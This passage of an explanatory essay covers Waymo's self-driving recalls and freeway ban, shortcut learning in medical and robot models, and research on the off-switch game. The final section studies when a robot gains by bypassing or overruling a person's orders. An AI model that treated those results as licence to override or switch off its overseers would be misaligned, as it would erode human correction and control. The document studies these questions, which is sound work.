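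An answer should also count as one more piece of evidence, to be combined with what the software already believes. Suppose the software thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that remote workers are right 95% of the time either way. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

That is far too high for driving past a bus with children around it. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, a "No" would have lowered it to 5%, but an initial estimate of 99% would have fallen only to 84%. The formula assumes that the worker's errors are independent of the software's. If both rely on the same poor image, the answer deserves even less weight. Nobody has published how sure the Austin car's software was, or how it combined the answer with its own estimate.

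A wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it removes the last protection for a child crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" delays the car. A company could let one worker's "Yes" hold a car in place but require a second opinion, or a matching result from the car's software, before a "No" releases it. Cars would then stand in the street more often, which causes problems too.

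The question combined two issues, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the car could not determine which one the "No" referred to. A still image taken between flashes would also show the red lights as off. Separate questions about the vehicle type, the lights and the stop arm would have given the software a chance to detect a contradiction.

Remote help is more limited when a car has little time to wait for it. The Austin car had stopped and could have waited for minutes. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so it may have passed a row of cones by the time a remote worker has looked at them. Waymo's construction-zone remedy therefore expanded remote assistance for cars that have already entered a zone and need to get out.

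### Changing the software or keeping the cars away

Waymo's remedies differed in what they changed:

| Problem | Limits on where or when cars drive | Software change |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | None in the recall | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Floods | From 20 April 2026 | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
| Construction zones | Freeway limits in April and again in May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
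| Closed freeway lanes | No freeway service from November 2026 | Still in development on 30 November 2026 |

Restricting where and when cars drive can work before anyone knows why their software failed. The same day its car entered the water, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit driving in places and weather with a higher risk of floods. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe a permanent remedy.

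Some restrictions are harder to design than others. Taking cars off freeways avoids every closed freeway lane, but the flood restriction works only where the company anticipates that water will collect. The company's weather controls have to make that inference instead of the car, though they can use forecasts and have hours to act rather than seconds. If they miss a flood, a car with the old software will again encounter water and fail to stop.

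A software change lets the service keep running, but engineers must show that it works in rare situations. It can also introduce new faults, as one update did with the school bus behaviour.

Waymo could have restricted its cars around school buses too. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that authorities in Texas asked the company to suspend service in their school districts, and that it declined because it believed its software changes were sufficient. Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025) quotes Waymo as believing that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or tracked school buses online to keep away from them. Those measures would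 have covered the January incident, whatever its cause, because a car that is nowhere near a school bus doesn't have to read its lights.

### What happened again

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished its update. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

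Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is some evidence that the behaviour has become less frequent, because at its earlier rate it would probably have led to some citations once schools reopened after the summer. But the number of citations also depends on how violations are detected. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

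The closed-lane errors recurred more clearly. After the May incidents, Waymo changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and its cars were due back on Bay Area freeways around the start of August. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the recall that followed, number 26E086. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Those 11 entries show that the June remedy was incomplete, but Waymo has not said how many miles its cars drove on freeways in each period, so we can't tell whether the remedy reduced the risk.

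In one incident, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the following week, which would match the three entries of 9 November.

Another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 who were running a *traffic break*, in which police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car went briefly onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A human driver would normally understand that officers holding back several lanes want everyone to stay behind them. Waymo has not given a cause, but the software may have treated the police vehicles as ordinary slow traffic and tried to get past.

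California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrections. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

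Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody was hurt near Burlingame. A spokesperson said Waymo is using the pause to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November, the only remedy for the closed-lane errors was to stop freeway rides.

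Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as 26E086, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of him or her. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software seems to have treated the instruction as ended when the officer disappeared from view. Uber's software at Tempe similarly discarded the information it had gathered about a pedestrian whenever her label changed. Waymo had completed an update for the hand-signal problem by 6 November.

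### A safer average and a shared mistake

Waymo defends its cars largely by citing their crash record. It claims they have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, over the miles they have driven with no one at the wheel. The comparison depends on choosing human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions, and Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable.

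In an independent assessment, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the rules around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though the company maintains that they did better than people. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and checking both equally carefully for violations. The five human drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street suggest that people are a poor standard in any case.

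Both figures could be right. An overall crash rate is an average across all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, so a rare situation hardly affects it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 injury crashes by human drivers involves a stopped school bus. Over the distance in which human drivers have 1,000 crashes, a fleet with ten times as many crashes around school buses and 82% fewer everywhere else would have about 10 around school buses and 180 elsewhere. Its total of 190 is still 81% below the human figure. The difference would be barely noticeable to a passenger or in city-wide statistics, but a child who takes the bus every day would face ten times the danger at the stop.

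Crash figures also leave out violations that end without a crash. Reports of the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta mention no collision, but 25 is too few to rule out anything but a very high risk. Even if each violation had an 11% chance of hitting a child, all 25 would end without a collision about one time in 20. The real risk is surely far lower, since most drivers who pass a school bus illegally hit nobody.

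Deaths are also too rare to draw firm conclusions from the fleet's mileage. US roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. At two million miles a week, they would reach about 240 million by November 2026, or more if the growth of the fleet is counted. Over that distance, average drivers would be involved in about three fatal crashes, and even six would be too few for a precise comparison. Injury crashes are more common, so Waymo's figure for them is statistically more reliable.

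Past miles predict a car's safety less well after its software changes. According to the company, the bus behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, after the cars had already driven those first 100 million miles. Koopman had argued that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles were driven with different software and had not predicted how safe the cars would be around school buses. The old record still has some value, since most of the system presumably carried over, but a company has to test each release in rare situations instead of relying on total miles driven.

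Human drivers make mistakes too, but mostly independently of one another. If 100 drivers pass a lane closure and each has a 1% chance of misreading it, on average one of them enters the closed lane. There is a 37% chance that none do, and the chance that seven or more do is below one in 10,000. If 100 cars instead run identical software that has a 1% chance of misreading this closure, the average is still one car, but there is a 99% chance that none enter and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Real cars arrive at different times and angles, so their errors are not perfectly correlated. Even so, 12 of the 13 entries that Waymo dated in its spring filing happened on two days.

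A road crew can cope with one car straying into its coned-off zone, and that car may even warn the workers to expect trouble. But if cars keep entering the same zone, each entry is another chance for any of the workers to be in a car's path.

If a person or program notices that one car has entered a closed lane, the company can use the same connection to mark the lane as closed for all the others within minutes. A car that failed to recognise the cones on the way in might still recognise the workers and machines behind them. Waymo's filing does not give the times of the seven entries on 18 May, so it is unclear how many a warning from the first car could have prevented.

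Repeated offences also mean something different when every car runs the same software. Koopman observes that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is slightly unfair, because one person driving 13,000 miles a year would need about 150 years to cover what Waymo's fleet drove in a week. But he also reports that only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offended again. A correct software update should fix the whole fleet at once, while a penalty corrects only the person who receives it, so violations that continue after an update are stronger evidence against Waymo's software than the same number spread among separate human drivers would be against any one of them.

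A reader replying to Koopman asked whether it would be worth accepting more danger in a few rare situations in exchange for far fewer deaths and injuries overall. It probably would be, if those were the only choices. But a company can usually keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger by withdrawing its cars from the situations they handle badly. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it closed its freeway service and kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

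## A hospital model that judged asthma protective, and robots that learn the wrong cue

Uber and Cruise could trace their cars' errors to their engineers' design choices. A program that learns from examples can also acquire a false rule that nobody wrote, because a pattern in accurate data may hold for a reason unrelated to the task. When a program relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, researchers call it *shortcut learning*. Robot policies now make such errors, and two older medical cases, from the 1990s and 2018, show how they arise and why ordinary testing misses them.

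### Pneumonia records from 78 hospitals

In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Among the 30% that each model ranked as most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, and the eight error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

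One of the eight methods produced written rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains that the project's doctors wanted about 99% of "low risk" labels to be correct. The researchers therefore made the program count a death among "low risk" patients as many times worse than a survivor labelled "high risk". With a ratio of 30 to 1, the program labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' standard.

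On one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program also produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule doesn't appear in either paper from the 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original study, describes it. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

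### How treatment reverses the pattern

Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 30 of 100 died (30%) | 75 of 1,000 died (7.5%) |
| No asthma | 40 of 1,000 died (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 died (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 died (11.2%) |

Asthma patients do worse under either kind of care. But 90% of them get intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients, so their overall death rate is lower. The 46 findings did not include treatment, so the models had only the equivalent of the overall death rates in the last column. More precise measurements of blood pressure or temperature would not have corrected the error.

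This mixing of influences is often called *confounding*. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them look directly related, but intensive care is a step between asthma and survival, since doctors order it partly because of the asthma. The 7.5% is a correct prediction for asthma patients who receive the usual care, but using it to decide who can do without that care leads to a false conclusion.

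Cooper and colleagues recognised the general danger and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could have tested this by sending patients home at random, but they considered that unethical. Instead, they suggested giving the finished model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing how their patients fared.

### Why the held-out records agreed with the model

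Researchers usually check a model on *held-out* records, which they set aside before training. Here those records came from the same hospitals as the training records, and the asthma patients in both sets had been treated in the same way. A model's prediction of a 7.5% risk of death for asthma patients would therefore match their death rate in the held-out records, which would also be about 7.5%.

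A safer model would even have scored worse on the test. Suppose a second model gives asthma patients a 30% risk of death, which is correct for ordinary care in the invented example. A common score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. For asthma patients, the first model, which would send them home, scores 0.075 × 0.925, or about 0.069. The second model's score is higher by (0.30 − 0.075)², which brings it to about 0.12.

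Records from a new hospital would have exposed the error only if that hospital treated asthma patients differently. The data already covered 78 hospitals in 23 states.

### A model that doctors could read

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the findings, scored 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the networks led by only about 0.02.

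The team nevertheless rejected the networks for use on patients. It assumed that they had also learned the asthma pattern, which it knew several ways to remove, but it worried more that they might have learned similar patterns nobody knew about. For instance, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might associate pregnancy with lower risk. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

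Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same patients with a model that is more flexible but still readable:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a graph showing how one finding changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of findings. The model had 56 such terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this task.

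The asthma graph again showed a lower risk of death. A doctor can set the model's asthma term to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A term of +1 multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 2.7. But the doctor can't get the right value from the records, because they contain too little about what happens to asthma patients without intensive care.

The researchers already knew about asthma, so finding it again was an easy test. More impressively, the graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients get earlier or more aggressive care, though the researchers had not confirmed that explanation. The heart-rate graph revealed a different problem. It had no readings between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database had recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

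Reading a model exposes a false pattern only if the reader recognises it as false. A doctor would immediately suspect "asthma lowers risk", but would miss a false pattern that sounded medically sensible. A model can also be too long to check in full. The same paper's model of hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers examined only the most important ones for individual patients. Deleting a suspicious input and retraining the model may also fail, because the model can learn the same pattern from a related input. Without the asthma column, for example, it might learn some of that pattern from wheezing.

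### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

An image has no list of 46 named findings to inspect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. The researchers then tested the network trained on both sources, including on images from a third source, in Indiana:

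| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Much of the network's 0.931 score on the combined set came from ranking Mount Sinai's images above the NIH's. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the same set. On Mount Sinai's images alone, the network did no better than the 0.815 it scored at an unfamiliar hospital, and on the NIH's alone it did worse. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show a loss of skill at the unfamiliar hospital. Which hospital an image came from was a confounder in the strict sense, since it affected both how the image looked and how likely the patient was to have a pneumonia label.

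Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the overall pneumonia rate in the training data at 5% and varying only how the cases were divided between the two sources. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on those sources and 0.641 in Indiana. When the rate was 5% at each, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

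Later work on COVID-19 found similar failures. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that models were accurate on images from familiar sources but performed poorly on others, and that they could rely on differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. Performance can also drop on new data from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that one model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second such dataset.

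Testing under changed conditions therefore catches some errors that held-out records miss, and it works on models that nobody can interpret. But a lower score does not show which cue is responsible, and the test misses misleading cues that exist everywhere, as in the asthma error. Zech and colleagues give another example, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapse could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

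### A robot arm that followed the camera

Many robot policies learn from demonstrations, which record what the robot's cameras saw and how it moved. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied π0, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers had already trained it on large robot datasets. The researchers then trained it further on a real arm with two tasks:

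- In 20 demonstrations from the left camera, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate.
- In 20 demonstrations from the right camera, it put a snack bag on the plate.

Both bags were on the table in every demonstration. A policy could reproduce all 40 demonstrations by following the instruction, or by ignoring it and choosing the bag according to the camera. Both rules fitted the data, much as several combinations of apples and oranges fitted the shopper's $10.

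The researchers swapped the pairings to separate the two rules, for example by asking for the snack bag while the policy received the left camera's view. They ran ten trials for each pairing. Reviewers watched the videos and gave 1 point if the arm clearly went for the wrong bag, half a point if its behaviour was ambiguous and none if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6, and the arm completed the right task in only 20% of trials. The policy had already seen both views and both instructions in training, so unfamiliar images did not cause the failures.

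The researchers then added demonstrations of a third task, placing paper in a basket, from both cameras. Each view now appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between them. The shortcut score fell to zero and success rose to 75%. Software-generated images of the original tasks from the other camera's position also helped, giving a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success. These percentages are rough because there were so few trials, but the improvement from 20% to 75% is large.

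More varied data does not always help. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations fell to zero, because each position now identified one task.

They show mathematically that if two sets of demonstrations share no views or instructions, the normalised mutual information between view and instruction is 4/(C + 4), where C adds up the variety of views and instructions within each set, measured in bits. A value of 1 means that each completely determines the other. The value is 1 when each set has one view and one instruction (C = 0), and falls to 1/3 when each set has four equally common views and four equally common instructions (C = 8). Even then, the view reveals which set a demonstration belongs to, which rules out half the instructions. Only overlap between the sets, such as the paper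 task, removes that clue.

Large collections of robot data have little such overlap. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories, and found that its component datasets shared only 165 of 182,158 tasks. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, which was a task from a different component dataset. The study does not establish which visual cue caused this.

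### Intervening on a suspected cue

Swapping the cameras is an example of intervening on a suspected cue. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a definition that explains the method. If u is what should determine the action a, and v is an irrelevant feature such as the background, a sound policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Engineers can test this by holding u fixed, changing v and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a robot is told to do one task but sees a view that its training data associates with another.

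The Pittsburgh team could have used this method on its neural networks by changing only "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and comparing the two predictions. This would have shown whether a network treated asthma as protective. Repeating the test for all 46 findings would have been easy, but there are also 1,035 possible pairs, and a doctor would have had to judge whether each result made medical sense. The method shows how a model responds to asthma in a record, not how asthma affects a patient.

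With images, the main difficulty is knowing what to change. Xing and colleagues knew to swap the cameras because they had created the false association themselves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method called Cupid that starts from observed failures instead. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In training, white backgrounds had appeared mostly with horizontal pulls. With a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. Cupid identified the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures, which were horizontal pulls against white backgrounds. Rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. Researchers don't have to guess the cue in advance, but the robot must fail first. That is acceptable when the failure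 only drops a book, but not when it could harm a patient or pedestrian.

### Whether to trust explanations of opaque models

Another approach is to produce an explanation of what an opaque model relies on, such as a *heatmap* that highlights the influential parts of an image. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these explanations. An explanation simple enough to understand must leave out part of a complex model, and the reader usually can't tell whether the missing part matters in a given case.

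Zech and colleagues' heatmaps show both the value and the limits of this method. For a network trained to identify the hospital, the maps highlighted a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. This was useful to know, but covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The researchers call such methods "inexact", and their pneumonia network had almost 7 million parameters.

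Explanations can also draw on a model's internal workings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that studies of robot policies have found internal features linked to memorised movements, and that instructions have little influence when the scene already determines what the robot does. The arm in the camera experiment behaved consistently with these findings, which makes the explanation more credible. It is sensible to treat an explanation of an opaque model as a hypothesis and test it by changing the suspected cue.

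A readable model avoids part of this dispute because its graphs are the calculation itself. But Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs still describe correlations. A graph can show exactly how a model uses asthma, but not why asthma patients survived.

### Feedback on situations a machine cannot tell apart

Some errors arise because two different situations look identical to a machine. People who can see the difference may reveal such a *blind spot* by objecting to what the machine does.

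Suppose a robot clears cups from a table by tipping them into a rack, and its camera can't see whether a cup is full. People watch it handle 20 cups and object three times. The robot can't tell those three cups from the other 17, so the objections look like inconsistent feedback. If observers object by mistake 5% of the time, three or more mistaken objections in 20 would occur about 8% of the time, so these three could still be mistakes. At the same error rate, mistakes alone would almost never produce 30 objections in 200. The robot could then conclude that its category "cup" leaves out an important difference. It still wouldn't know which cups were full, so it would have to ask, keep every cup upright or weigh each one first.

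This kind of feedback works only if the observers see the rare situation and notice something the machine misses. They may also approve a correct action that the machine took for the wrong reason, such as picking up the correct bag because of the camera's position.

In the pneumonia case, doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care because they judged them to be at high risk. Comparing those decisions with the model's "low risk" list could have exposed the conflict. But the project existed because doctors were probably admitting some patients who didn't need hospital care, so a disagreement could mean either that the model had made a dangerous mistake or that it had found a patient who would be safe at home.

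## Robots that infer what a person wants and may have to doubt the answer

The same ambiguity arises whenever a person's instruction contradicts a robot's conclusion. The robot may have measured something the person can't see, in which case obeying may be wrong, or the person may want something the robot's software does not represent, in which case obeying is right. Researchers have studied the choice of whether to obey mostly with small mathematical games, and in a few experiments with people pushing a real robot arm.

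### What a robot gains by letting a person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which may be positive or negative. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it has only probabilities for U. It has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
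- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's probabilities. Without the person, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

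E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a kitchen robot is about to throw away a half-empty jar. It calculates a 60% chance that doing so is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the robot acts alone, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to the owner, who stops it in the bad cases, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, a gain of 4.

The gain from waiting is never negative, because the person's decision gives the robot free information, but it is zero for a robot that is certain. If the robot puts the chance of +10 at 100%, it expects 10 whether it waits or not. The formula uses only the robot's own probabilities, so a robot that is wrongly certain also calculates a gain of zero. It therefore can't tell from its calculation that, if the true odds are still 60 to 40, acting alone leaves the owner 4 worse off on average than waiting.

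### When the person makes mistakes

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of what a person wants prefers to wait for that person's decision only if the person never errs. Their example of a person whom a machine should overrule is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not give the child an off switch.

In the jar example, let the owner choose wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 6 − 10e, which is better than the 2 from acting without waiting as long as e is below 40%, the robot's own chance of being wrong. When a good and a bad outcome matter equally, the robot should defer if the person's error rate is lower than its own, so a robot that is 95% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Higher stakes favour waiting, so if the loss from throwing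 away the wrong jar is 100 instead of 10, the same robot should wait even for an owner who errs a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics are enough to decide the robot's choice.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants defers to the person more but achieves less for them, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

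### When each side knows something different

In the original game the person knows everything that matters, which is a poor description of a robot with better sensors than its user. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side part of the information. In their example, a software assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

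| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. The best rule is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Bypassing the user in some cases is therefore the best policy, even though the assistant shares the user's interests and the user is perfectly rational.

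Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely decide alone. A robot that could pass on all its relevant information could therefore always defer. In the file example, this would raise the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, because the user would allow the code only in the two good cases. Partial communication is less dependable. In some of the games, letting the assistant send one more message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. The model has only one round and assumes that asking carries no penalty, but a moving car may not have time to report its measurements.

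### Inferring wishes from orders

An off switch conveys only yes or no. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a person who gives a robot one order after another and sometimes orders the wrong thing. Each action has a list of features, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes, and its value is a weighted sum of them:

value = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

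The φs are the features, and the θs are weights that express what the person wants. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the person's orders. The person is less likely to make serious mistakes than trivial ones, so the orders are useful evidence even though some are wrong. The robot then takes the action that scores highest under its estimated weights, which may differ from the latest order.

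A blindly obedient robot can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on the average of its posterior, does at least as well on average in every round as an obedient one, and strictly better unless the person always orders the best action. Over a long series of orders, the person's mistakes average out, much as a rangefinder's noise does over repeated readings. As the robot's estimates improve, it obeys only the orders that are best.

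Averaging does not remove bias, however, and the bias here comes from missing features. A delivery robot's software might represent time and noise but not wet floors. If a person keeps sending the robot the long way round because someone has just mopped the shorter corridor, the software treats these orders as mistakes and may overrule them. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with superfluous features were more obedient than robots with exactly the right ones, and still achieved the full benefit in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

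They also propose a test for missing ones. It relies on maximum likelihood, a method that picks the weights under which the observed orders are most probable. After a single order, a robot using this method would choose the ordered action itself, as long as some set of weights makes that action best. Sometimes no weights do. If three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of two features, the middle action can never be the sole best choice, because any weights that make the third worse than the middle make the first better. A person who orders the middle action has either slipped or cares about something else. The test uses this as follows:

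1. The robot obeys the first several orders, whatever they are.
2. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
3. If nearly all the choices match, it starts acting on its inferences. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

With a trial period of ten orders, the simulated robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. A real designer would have to set the threshold carefully, because one mismatch in ten lowers the share of matches to 90%. Under a strict threshold, a single slip by the person would keep the robot obedient indefinitely.

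### A robot arm that estimates whether it understands a push

People correct robot arms by pushing them, and a push contains less information than an order. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes an arm away from her body because it is too close. The arm's software represents height above the table but not distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so ordinary learning software wrongly infers that she wants it nearer the table, even though the arm measured the push correctly.

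The researchers extended their method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their model assumes that a person wants a better path for the arm but also wants to save effort. The probability of a push u is proportional to

exp(−β[θ·Φ(x) + λ‖u‖²])

Here x is the path that the push would produce, Φ(x) adds up the known features along it, and θ holds their weights, this time as costs. The strength of the push is ‖u‖, and λ sets how much effort matters. The number β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the model. If it is zero, the pushes look random to the robot, and if it is very large, they look almost perfectly efficient.

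Earlier methods fixed β in advance, so the robot only looked for the weights that fit best. A car's software labelled a sofa a vehicle in the same way. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the person's behaviour and call it *situational confidence*. If β is low for every possible θ, none of the known features explains what the person is doing.

Calculating β and θ together takes too long while someone is pushing, so the software uses a shortcut:

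1. It measures the push and calculates how the push changes the known features.
2. It finds u*, the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. It estimates β as k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push.
4. It compares this estimate with those from earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew whether the software had the relevant feature. This gives w, the probability that known features explain the new push.
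5. It changes each weight by w times the usual amount.

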